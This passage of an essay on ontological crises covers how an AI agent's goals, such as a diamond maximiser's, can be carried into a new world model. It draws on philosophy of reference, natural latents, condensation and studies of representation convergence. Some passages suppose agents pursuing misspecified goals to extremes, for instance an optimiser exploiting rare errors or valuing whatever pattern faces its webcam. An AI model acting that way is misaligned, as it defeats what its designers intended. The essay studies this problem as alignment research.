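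Matching is much easier if the agent knows how its new variables relate to the old ones. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider models in which each concept has its own block of variables. They prove that a reversible change of representation is guaranteed to preserve every causal abstraction built on the blocks only if it re-encodes each block separately and then, at most, reorders the variables. The agent must also update its record of which block represents which concept.

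A change that mixes the blocks can break this arrangement. Suppose one old variable records whether the compressor works and another records whether the door is open. The new model keeps the door variable but replaces the compressor variable with one that records whether exactly one of those two things is true. No single variable now represents the compressor, but the agent can still work out from the two variables together whether the compressor works. A utility function that depends on the compressor is therefore as well defined as before. In general, the agent can keep its goal through any reversible change, however much the change mixes the variables, as long as it knows what the change was.

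The discovery often supplies this knowledge. Physicists who adopted special relativity also learned how velocities combine in the new theory and how the old rule approximates the new one at low speeds. An agent that found its fifth cell by walking from old cell 2 towards old cell 3 would know that old cell 3 had become cell 4. De Blanc's algorithm doesn't use this information, since its only inputs are the two finished models. But a record of the discovery would not settle the case of the frozen vaccine, because the agent could know exactly which new states it used to call "cold" and still not know whether its designers would have wanted the frozen one to count.

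## What should an old concept refer to in a new theory?

The designers of the cold store used the word "cold" without thinking about frozen vaccine. If the word already had a definite meaning that either covered frozen vaccine or excluded it, the agent could use that meaning instead of guessing what the designers wanted. Philosophers of language have studied the closely related question of what a scientific word refers to after the theory around it changes. An agent would act differently depending on which of their theories it followed.

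### Reference by sample

Putnam (1973) imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes and oceans seems just like water but has a long and complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. The people there call it "water", and visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word means the same on both planets, until they analysed the liquid. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, uses the example to argue that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. Two people who know no chemistry, one on each planet, may have exactly the same thoughts about "water", yet one is talking about H<sub>2</sub>O and the other about XYZ.

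This suggests that designers should specify a goal with samples instead of a definition. "Diamond" would mean whatever has the same inner make-up as the sample stones. The agent could then be wrong about the make-up without being wrong about the goal. Its belief that atoms are indivisible would be a mistake about diamond, and it would correct that mistake when it discovered the nucleus.

Any sample belongs to many kinds, so a sample alone doesn't settle what a word refers to. A cut diamond is also a crystal, a gemstone and a piece of carbon. In *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, Schloeder describes a repair by Stanford and Kitcher, who add a list of properties and some contrasting samples. The word then refers to whatever inner make-up helps to cause all the listed properties in the samples and is absent from the contrasts. If the designers list hardness and transparency and include graphite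 among the contrasts, the make-up must include how the carbon atoms bond, because graphite is carbon too.

Even a perfect theory of what a word refers to may not capture what people want. Suppose an agent has to keep a village on Twin Earth supplied with water. By Putnam's theory, the lakes there contain XYZ rather than water, so the agent would import H<sub>2</sub>O, even though the villagers could drink XYZ. Putnam (1982) considers a similar question about translation in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*. He would translate the Twin Earth word as "water", and would decide whether to add a footnote about XYZ based on why he was translating.

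### Reference by role

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, which appeared in 1970, the philosopher David Lewis argues that a new scientific term gets its meaning from the part it plays in the theory that introduces it. He writes the whole theory as one sentence, *T*[τ<sub>1</sub> … τ<sub>n</sub>], in which the τs are the new terms and people already understand every other word. Replacing the new terms with variables leaves a formula that some list of real things may or may not satisfy. The claim that some list does satisfy it is the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey:

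$$\exists x_1\ldots\exists x_n\;T[x_1\ldots x_n]$$

Lewis's rule is that if exactly one list satisfies the formula, the terms name the things on that list. If no list does, or several do, the terms name nothing.

Suppose that in the old theory, carbon atoms make up most of charcoal, can each bond to four others and cannot be split. Real carbon atoms can be split, so nothing fits the whole description. Under the strict rule, "carbon" then names nothing, and the diamond maximiser is right to ignore ordinary diamonds. But Lewis also lets the terms name the things on a list that satisfies a slightly weaker theory, if there is exactly one such list. Atoms with six protons fit once the claim about splitting is dropped. Nothing comes close to fitting the description of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and presumably the same is true of witches.

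This partly supplies the test that the old utility function lacked, since it separates carbon from witches. The designers would still have to decide how close a match must be, and Lewis gives no figure. If the standard is too strict, nothing will count as carbon for the agent, but if it is too loose, the agent might count herbalists as witches. The designers would also have to decide which of the old claims are minor, and a jeweller and a chemist might disagree about that.

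Lewis thinks scientists can reasonably hope for a single match because the vocabulary they already understand is so varied. He would not be surprised if someone who used only a language of observations found several matches. De Blanc's matrix φ has a similar limitation. Only actions and observations keep their meaning from one model to the next, so φ can't be used to distinguish two freezers that behave alike. One more shared word, such as "generator", would be enough to distinguish them.

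Any theory of reference has to explain why "carbon" still refers to something after our theories change and why "witch" refers to nothing. Hao reports in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that theories based on description have trouble explaining how a term keeps its reference, while critics say causal theories like Putnam's make reference too easy. If "witch" refers to whatever caused the illnesses that people blamed on witches, then witches exist and many of them are bacteria. An agent that followed this rule would never find out that its goal rested on a mistake.

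### One word for two quantities

Sometimes an old concept has two good successors in a new theory. Hartry Field discussed Newton's "mass" as an example in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Relativity has a proper mass, which is the same at every speed, and a relativistic mass, which equals the proper mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that a Newtonian who spoke of mass partially referred to both, without definitely referring to either.

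The Newtonian concept of mass could refer to either rest mass or relativistic mass in special relativity. Newtonians never had to choose between them because the two are almost equal at everyday speeds. For a car at 30 metres per second, they differ by about five parts in 10^15. But suppose a Newtonian tells an agent to give a 10-kilogram probe as much mass as possible, and the agent can either bolt on another kilogram or accelerate the probe to 60% of the speed of light. Bolting on the kilogram raises both quantities to 11 kilograms, while accelerating the probe raises its relativistic mass to 12.5 kilograms and leaves its rest mass at 10, so the agent has to decide which quantity the instruction refers to.

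| | Proper mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Add a kilogram, leave it at rest | 11 kg | 11 kg |
| Accelerate it to 60% of light speed | 10 kg | 12.5 kg |

If Field is right, studying Newtonian usage could not reveal which action the instruction called for. An agent that seeks extreme outcomes is also likely to go beyond the speeds at which the ambiguity was harmless.

Field's answer is more useful here than Lewis's. On Lewis's view, "mass" would name nothing because two quantities fit it, so every plan would score the same. On Field's view, "mass" partially refers to both, so the agent can still rank plans when both quantities give the same order, as with adding two kilograms versus adding one.

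### Rescuing the utility function

A theory of reference only explains what words refer to, so someone could accept that heat is molecular motion and still see no reason to care about molecular motion. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* states Yudkowsky's principle that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. The title plays on "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for the old observations. For example, astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise.

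In Yudkowsky's example, people value warmth in the world for its own sake, whether or not anyone feels it. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Someone pictures the moving particles, gets no sense of warmth from the picture, and concludes in horror that the universe contains no heat and that the feeling of heat is an illusion.

This is much the same mistake as concluding that love can't exist in a world of atoms. Yudkowsky replies that physics has shown only that heat has parts. The further claim that heat with parts is worthless is a value judgment, even when it is phrased as the factual claim that "there is no such thing as heat". People who reject that judgment can practise imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast particles. Yudkowsky says this is not self-deception, because the warmth is really there.

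He then compares three agents. The confused agent still has its old feelings about warmth, knows that they don't fit the new theory, and wants to resolve the conflict. The indifferent agent has erased all its feelings about warmth. The heat-valuing agent feels about molecular motion the way people used to feel about warmth.

The indifferent agent and the heat-valuing agent are both consistent. Suppose each must choose between a warm planet with three libraries and a cold one with four. Each library is worth 1 to either agent, and a warm planet is worth 10 to the heat-valuing one.

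| | Warm, three libraries | Cold, four libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agent | 3 | 4 |
| Heat-valuing agent | 13 | 4 |

Neither agent has circular preferences like Omohundro's traveller, and neither wants to become the other. The heat-valuing agent predicts that an indifferent successor would choose the cold planet, a loss of 9 by its present values. The indifferent agent predicts that a heat-valuing successor would choose the warm planet, a loss of 1 by its own. The confused agent wants to be consistent, but becoming either agent would make it consistent, so this desire gives it no reason to prefer one.

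Yudkowsky accepts this and appeals to intuition instead. Someone who has not yet settled on any rules will probably not find it very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

The appeal may well persuade people, but it would have no effect on the diamond maximiser, which has a definite utility function and isn't confused. Arbital grants that arguments for valuing heat would not persuade an agent already indifferent to it. The designers would have to build the default into the agent before it made the discovery.

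The agent would also need instructions for cases where the default gives no clear answer. If people had thought of the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same thing, they might go on valuing both after learning that the two have nothing physical in common, or they might decide that peppers had never mattered. People might also have come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and to value the fluid. They could then look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky suggests that they could also return to the simple liking for warmth that they had before the theory, and attach that to molecular motion. Similarly, someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants, and then lost their faith, could return to the moral feelings that came before the doctrine.

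Retracing steps requires some record of how the value arose. A utility function that counts witches doesn't record the wish to prevent disease that led to it. It also isn't clear how far back to go. People aren't born believing that every thinking being has rights, and Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology, which taught that souls are equal, seems to have helped turn people against slavery. A procedure that discarded every conviction that arose partly from a factual mistake might discard the belief in universal rights. He considers letting one person reject any procedure whose results horrified them, but adds that an ancient Greek might have been horrified at how little later people thought of a glorious death in battle.

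### Carbon-14, mothers and chimpanzees

In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances that chemists could tell apart by atomic weight but not by any chemical test. The end product of radium, then called Radium G, should have had an atomic weight of 206.0, while the official figure for lead was 207.1. Soddy predicted that Radium G would be lead, but his colleague Alexander Russell thought it was a different element that chemists could not separate from lead.

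Schloeder finds no sign that anyone argued over what "lead" really meant. For about a decade, chemists spoke of Radium G both as lead and as a separate element. They then settled on one element with several isotopes, apparently because it was convenient. Schloeder concludes that the earlier meaning of "lead" had not determined whether Radium G was lead. If samples had already fixed the word's meaning, there would have been a fact about this, and chemists should have tried to discover it instead of making a decision.

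Defenders of the sample theory can reply that the fact existed but nobody noticed it, and the lack of debate is fairly weak evidence against them. But it is hard to say what experiment the chemists could have done to discover it, so a fact of this kind would not have helped them, and it would not help an agent either.

Yudkowsky raises the same question about the diamond-making agent, which could count carbon-14 as carbon or exclude it. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons and is radioactive, with half of it turning into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Designers could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether to include it, because they want the diamonds for different purposes. Those who want jewellery for next year might not mind carbon-14, though they might worry about the radiation, while those who want crystals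 that will outlast civilisation have a good reason to exclude it.

The word "mother" became ambiguous when doctors made it possible for one woman to produce an egg and another to carry the child. Suppose a hospital's agent must contact the mother of every newborn. It should contact the woman who produced the egg if the purpose is to warn her about an inherited disease, and the woman who gave birth if the purpose is to check on her recovery. Giving each woman half the weight would suit neither purpose.

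Yudkowsky treats the moral status of chimpanzees as another problem of this kind. People are used to valuing whole human minds, but once they learn that minds have parts, they must decide how to value an animal that has some of those parts. A chimpanzee can plan and may feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and does not use language with sentences nested inside each other. A complete map of its brain would not settle how much to care about it. An agent that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would be making a moral judgment about chimpanzees, even if its designers considered the change a technical update.

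These are judgments of value because the choice changes which outcomes the agent prefers but not what it predicts, so no later observation can show that it chose wrongly. Yudkowsky suggests splitting the problem into a formal method that handles ordinary carbon and a way to spot borderline cases and ask people about them. That seems sensible, although the agent would need to recognise a case as borderline before it could ask.

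### Do people go through ontological crises?

*Ontological Crisis in Humans*, by Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, compares people with a robot that collects loose change around a house. The robot's utility function takes in a list of everyday objects with their shapes and colours. When a prankster replaces the robot's model of the world with one based on particle physics, the function no longer receives the input it requires, and the robot crashes.

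People have learned particle physics and still function, and Dai thinks this is because they never replaced their everyday model of the world with it. They still divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and they treat pain as though it were a label attached to a person. They use physics to improve particular predictions but leave the everyday model, and the values that depend on it, unchanged. So they don't have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain.

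Dai doubts the arrangement will last if people can run many copies of themselves or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. A selfish person's model now has one object marked "self". With a thousand candidates, that person would have to decide what selfishness means. Dai also thinks writers on the subject dismiss nihilism too quickly. Evolution assembled the everyday model haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate values out of it.

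One reader answers that the translation already exists. The world produces a person's everyday picture of it, and the person judges the picture, so the two steps together assign a value to the world:

$$U_{\text{new}}(w)=U_{\text{old}}\big(m(w)\big)$$

Here *w* describes the world in terms of particles, and *m*(*w*) is the everyday picture that a person would form in that world. This would get the robot working again. But *m* includes the person's mistakes, so a convincing counterfeit coin would count as a coin, and *m* is no help in worlds that the everyday picture can't represent, such as one with a thousand selves.

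People also disagree about whether anyone has been through a real crisis of this sort. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith as an example. Dai considers it a mild one at most, because a world of people and matter is much like a world of gods, people and matter with zero gods. Another reader points out that removing the gods could still change a great deal. A believer who thinks displeasing God is worse than any amount of other harm has in practice been ignoring other harms, and would have to start weighing them after losing faith.

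Other readers see no crisis. One says that learning apples are made of atoms has never made them hard to eat. Another was depressed for two weeks after concluding that life had no point, then recovered and enjoyed life more than before. These replies are good evidence that people cope, but they aren't evidence against Dai's explanation of how, since people who kept their everyday model would find apples no harder to eat.

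### Do values survive better theories?

In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Richard Ngo asks whether people's values would converge or diverge as they understood the world better. One example compares an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, with a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. Little changes for the utilitarian, but the egoist now has some reason to care about people who are partly the same person as the egoist, so their values move closer together.

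The other example goes the opposite way, because two people with almost the same values would end up living quite differently. Both think it very wrong to coerce others. Both come to see the mind as a collection of smaller agents that want different things, and must then decide whether it is coercion when the moral part uses guilt to overrule the rest. One decides it isn't and carries on as before, while the other decides it is and stops obeying the guilt.

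Ngo's question depends on what counts as a reasonable translation, since a person can always act as if the old theory were true. If someone still values souls but no longer thinks they are a meaningful concept, Ngo would tell them that they are being irrational. If they didn't mind being irrational, Ngo would warn them that others could exploit them. This warning would not work on the diamond maximiser, because its preferences are consistent.

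Ngo is more hopeful about agreement on rationality than on morality, and was encouraged by functional decision theory. In this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running. A selfish agent that reasons this way can behave rather like an altruistic one. This changes how the agent pursues its goal, but the goal itself remains selfish.

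Some of Ngo's readers have argued online that real values survive every such change. People did not stop caring about each other when they learned that humans consist of atoms. A child who expects cake at home and finds none loses a belief but still likes cake, and these readers think a believer who stops believing in God is in the same position. Others replied that cake is good whether or not there is any in the house, but many believers think other things are good only because God exists. One of them imagined a robot that values only pleasant experiences and discovers that nothing in its universe can have any.

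The optimists have a good point when the valued thing still exists under a new description. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong similarly says that a car in an unusual colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change of ontology it may be quite unclear how to extend a concept. Some optimists suggest defining values as whatever survives a change of theory. That would make their claim true by definition, but nobody could then know what an agent valued until it had stopped making discoveries.

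William Gillis takes almost the opposite view in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), arguing that people survive changes of theory because their values are not fixed. A person weighs things differently in the morning than in the evening, and also carries rough simulations of other people. Each of these perspectives handles a discovery differently, some better than others, and the brain merges the results. Gillis reasons that if this is the only way to get through an ontological crisis, any mind able to do original science must let its values drift. An agent rigidly committed to making paperclips therefore could not do the science it would need to become really dangerous.

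The argument depends on that "if", and Gillis does not prove that there is no other way. With unlimited computing power, AIXI-atomic could predict quantum experiments without ever changing its goal. A more practical agent could use a new theory to make predictions and an old model to judge the outcomes, which is roughly what Dai thinks people do. Gillis also accepts that an agent whose values drift might still be dangerous, with some stranger goal in place of paperclips. And an agent that stayed open to new physics by giving up its goal of making diamonds would be no use to designers who wanted diamonds.

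## Are some concepts guaranteed to survive a change of model?

If an agent could tell in advance which of its concepts will survive a change of theory, it would not have to wait until it had stopped making discoveries. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition that an agent can check using only its present model. If a latent variable meets the condition, its value can be worked out from any other model that makes the same predictions about certain observations and fully explains how those observations depend on each other.

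They describe the problem using two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned different models of the same environment. Bob's latent variables may look nothing like Alice's, because two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. For an ontological crisis, we can think of Alice as the agent before a discovery and Bob as the same agent after it.

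### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob first have to agree on a way to divide their observations into at least two parts, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, which might come from different places or times. A latent variable Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent given Λ:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

If a die may be loaded and we don't know how, a run of sixes makes us expect more sixes. Once we know the loading, we learn nothing more about later rolls from earlier ones, so the loading mediates between them.

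A latent variable is redundant if each part alone is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

For example, the colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant over small patches of the bicycle, because any one patch shows it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The example compares two regions some distance apart, each with a great many molecules. The molecules in either region give a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is approximately redundant. It also approximately mediates between the regions, because the molecules move chaotically and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one region from the details of the other.

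Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Other mediators can contain unnecessary information. For example, the temperature together with the position of one molecule in the first region still mediates, but the second region contains no information about where that molecule is. A redundant variable can also contain too little information to mediate. Whether the gas is above freezing can be determined from either region, but it doesn't mediate, because the exact temperature of one region would still help to predict the other.

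### The guarantee

The proof depends on a simpler result, that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between the two parts, and Alice has a variable that she can compute from either part. Given the value of Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, so anything Alice computes from *X*<sub>1</sub> is independent of anything she computes from *X*<sub>2</sub>. But her two calculations always give the same answer, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. If each could come out "hot" or "cold" with equal probability, for example, they would disagree half the time. Alice's variable therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's latent, so it is a function of Bob's latent.

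Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and she wants a guarantee that it is a function of Bob's latent. She knows only that Bob's latent also mediates and that the two models give the same probabilities for *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's mediator determines it by the argument above. To prove the other direction, suppose Bob uses *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent. This is a mediator because *X*<sub>1</sub>, once fixed, can't vary and so is independent of everything else. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her latent must be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. Bob could equally have used *X*<sub>2</sub>, so her latent must also be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub>, which makes it redundant as well as a mediator.

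Bob can always recover Alice's latent from his own, but his may contain a great deal that she can't recover. If both latents are natural, though, each determines the other.

### Examples with numbers

Suppose *X*<sub>1</sub> consists of a random bit *S* and a private bit of noise, and *X*<sub>2</sub> consists of a copy of *S* and its own noise. Then *S* is a natural latent. Bob might use *S*, the whole of *X*<sub>1</sub>, or *S* together with tomorrow's weather, and in each case he could recover *S*. If Alice's latent also included the noise from *X*<sub>1</sub>, it would still mediate, but Bob could not recover that noise if he used *S* alone.

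Real observations rarely agree perfectly, so suppose the second copy of *S* is wrong 1% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error as entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, on a scale where the result of a fair coin flip is worth 1 bit. Someone who sees only *X*<sub>2</sub> has a remaining uncertainty about *S* of

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01-0.99\log_2 0.99\approx 0.08\text{ bits}$$

For two observations, their general bound on Bob's uncertainty is the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, or 0.16 bits here. A tighter bound holds because *X*<sub>1</sub> contains *S* exactly. Given Bob's latent, *X*<sub>2</sub> adds no information about *X*<sub>1</sub>, and so none about *S*. Bob's latent must then be at least as informative about *S* as *X*<sub>2</sub> is, so his uncertainty is at most 0.08 bits. His best guess at *S* would be wrong at most about 4% of the time.

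Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree, and the first batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the second median. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch estimates the bias to within roughly 0.03 in either direction, so about 6% of coins are too nearly fair for the first batch to show which side they favor. For those coins, the second median is almost equally likely to be heads or tails.

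The coin's bias is an exact mediator, meaning that the two batches of flips are independent given the bias, so it should approximately determine the median. The general bound on the uncertainty left in the median is about 0.12 bits, and tracking the two redundancy errors separately reduces it to 0.058. The median is not a natural latent, because knowing that one batch had 900 heads predicts the other batch much better than knowing it was "mostly heads". The exact bias isn't one either, because no finite number of flips determines it. Rounding the bias makes it easier to determine from either batch but also makes it a worse mediator, and the same trade-off applies to the temperature of a finite region of gas.

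The error bound also depends on how an agent divides its data. The bound grows with the number of observations, so it is loose for 1,000 separate rolls of a die and much tighter if the agent treats the rolls as two batches of 500.

Sometimes there is no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts share some fact that each determines with certainty, and are independent given that fact. Suppose two bits agree 80% of the time. The only thing each bit determines with certainty is a constant, which doesn't explain why they tend to agree. Using the first bit as the latent gives a redundancy error of 0.72 bits, out of a possible 1.

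### What the guarantee covers after a discovery

The result helps with the diamond maximiser. Suppose every stone the agent has examined is either diamond or glass, and it can measure hardness with one instrument and how much a stone bends light with another. Either test identifies diamond almost perfectly, and among stones of either kind, the two tests' errors are unrelated. "Diamond" is then approximately a natural latent over the two tests. Any new theory that predicts the same results and explains why the tests agree must contain enough information to tell diamond from glass, whether or not it mentions indivisible carbon atoms.

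Even when Bob's latent contains the necessary information, the function that recovers "diamond" from it could be extremely hard to find or compute, as with AIXI's programs.

The two models must also agree about the observations, but an agent usually adopts new physics because it predicts something different. Wentworth and Lorell answer that a scientist can look for natural latents over the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. This seems right, but it does not settle the hard cases. For example, the theorem gives no reason to choose between proper mass and relativistic mass for the fast probe, because Newton's theory and relativity predict different observations at such speeds.

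The gas example also assumes some physics, because its observations are the detailed states of the molecules, which belong to a particular ontology. De Blanc's temperature agent, which gives up classical atoms, would have to restate the condition in terms both theories share, such as thermometer readings.

An agent's actions can also cause problems by changing which observations occur. A diamond maximiser might create a material as hard as diamond that bends light like glass. Tests of hardness and refraction would then give conflicting results, and "diamond" would no longer be redundant over them. The error bounds are also averages, so, as with approximate causal abstractions, they may allow large errors in the rare cases that an optimiser seeks out. If the observations are frames from a webcam, the natural latent may be whatever pattern is in front of the lens.

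What people care about may not be a natural latent either. Suppose a patient is in pain and tells nobody. If the pain affects only one of the chosen observations, it resembles the private noise in the example with *S*, and some model that makes the same predictions about those observations won't determine it. Even if people's values are functions of latent variables, the theorem doesn't show that those variables are natural.

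However, the rival model in that argument uses *X*<sub>1</sub> to explain *X*<sub>1</sub>, which hardly explains anything. Wentworth and Lorell say that only natural latents are guaranteed to survive "absent further constraints", so limiting the rivals to well-organised models might protect more concepts.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation compares models that organise their information efficiently. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it using the example of an information desk. Clerks answer questions from notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

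Ordinary compression makes the whole library as short as possible, even if reading any part of it requires unpacking everything. Condensation instead rewards storing information shared by several answers in one notebook, under the right labels.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example that is easy to check by hand. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". The topic carries 1 bit of information, and each word choice carries 1 more. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to read under three ways of filing them.

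| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored in full | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic stored once, labelled with all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic labelled with words 2 and 3 only; word 1 stored in full | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The second system uses exactly as much information as the answers contain, so no system can do better. Here the topic is also a natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic.

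A condensation is perfect if the notebooks needed to answer any set of questions hold, in total, only as much information as the answers. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, explain that if two condensations of the same observations are perfect, then for any group of those observations, the notebooks whose labels include the whole group contain the same information in both, although it may be divided up differently. They show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which a single notebook holds everything the observations share.

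Condensation therefore covers a whole system of concepts, some wider in scope than others. It still requires both models to start from the same observations, so it has the same difficulty with new physics. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) discusses condensations that are only nearly perfect. In that case, concepts in the two models should correspond one to one if their scopes differ enough. Otherwise, a small set of concepts in one model determines each concept in the other. A tree and its branches can be too close in scale for a one-to-one correspondence, because seeing the tree's overall shape already depends on seeing some of its branches.

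Eisenstat's worked example of a nearly perfect condensation involves sums of dice rolls, and he would like less artificial examples. Demski points out that some data has no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, but did not test whether two methods that score well find the same concepts.

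### Do separately trained networks converge?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Kirchner attributes to Wentworth, is roughly that many different minds in the same environment will come to use much the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems suggest a reason, which they present as an intuition without a proof. A system with little capacity for passing information from one observation to the prediction of another should tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a system with unreliable inputs should tend to track whatever is redundant. They also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have mostly worked out the possible meanings beforehand.

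Researchers can look for convergence directly in neural networks. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called representations, which researchers can compare between networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that these representations become more alike as networks become more capable, even when one network processes images and another text.

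Some of the original evidence was an effect of the networks' size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that longer lists of numbers produce more chance resemblance, and that networks with more layers give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match to report. To correct for both effects, they shuffled which image went with which text and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

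Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. Another measure is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, which would be about 1% for unrelated networks. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances.

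You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement between networks extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, they joined all 1,024 items using the shortest possible set of links, then counted the links that two networks had in common. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain. They then required distances to agree as well, so that a 10% difference reduced a match to about 39% of its full weight. The neighbour score fell to 39% of its previous value and the link score to 35%. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, but the tendency for more capable models to agree more also weakened. Two networks might therefore agree on which stones resemble diamond but not on how closely, which would matter for borderline cases.

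Similar structure doesn't establish that two networks represent the same thing, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues. If every diamond in a set of photographs lies on black velvet, one network could group the photographs by the stone and another by the cloth, and each photograph would have the same neighbours in both. Measures of structural similarity also don't test for mediation or redundancy, so they bear on the natural abstraction hypothesis only indirectly.

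*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a contrary result. Among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. Size can inflate CKA scores, so I put less weight on those two numbers than on the paper's finding that the models' representations agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

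A common vocabulary may be possible even if networks don't arrive at it separately. Researchers often analyze a network's representations with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each one as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models from different families. It captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' representations as four separate dictionaries did. When researchers train dictionaries separately and match them afterwards, only some features correspond, and this can happen even with the same data. But the shared dictionary was trained to use the same features across models, so its success shows that the models can share a vocabulary, not that each would have found it separately.

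Most of these networks process text or still images, but an agent also needs to predict the effects of its actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of prediction in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, using five simulated environments, including mazes, a rope and loose grains. They trained the same kind of predictor on top of different vision networks, whose weights they kept fixed. When the vision network was a transformer, the predictors generally became more alike during training. Their similarity usually fell at first and then often recovered, so they were not simply inheriting it from their vision networks.

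With ResNet, an older kind of vision network, the predictor never came to resemble the others. It also planned much worse in most of the environments. But in one maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based models (72% to 74%). So at least in a simple environment, a model can perform about as well as others without sharing their representation.

The closest evidence to a change of physics comes from models of matter. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models took the positions of atoms in space as input and others took a line of text describing the molecule, yet their representations of small molecules were significantly aligned. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately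 had representations more similar to the best model's. One exception, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but had a representation unlike those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that what MACE-OFF learned transfers less well, and one of the other strong models did much better than MACE-OFF on a more varied set of molecules.

Nearly all the models performed poorly when tested on structures very different from the ones in their training data, but their representations became more alike overall, because they all left out much the same information. An agent that took agreement between models as a sign of a real concept would be misled in the unfamiliar situations where it most needed that sign. Many of the materials models had also learned from calculations based on density functional theory, an approximate method for working out how electrons behave.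 Their agreement may partly reflect that shared theory, so it is weak evidence that their concepts would survive a different one.

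## How can a valued thing be found inside a learned model?

A new model may contain enough information to tell diamond from glass even if no one knows where in the model to find it. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes this difficulty for an AI system trying to help a person. The person cares about latent variables in their own model of the world, such as whether a stranger is happy. The system uses a different model, which predicts better, and has to work out which variables in that model, if any, correspond to the stranger's happiness.

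### Why ranking pictures does not help

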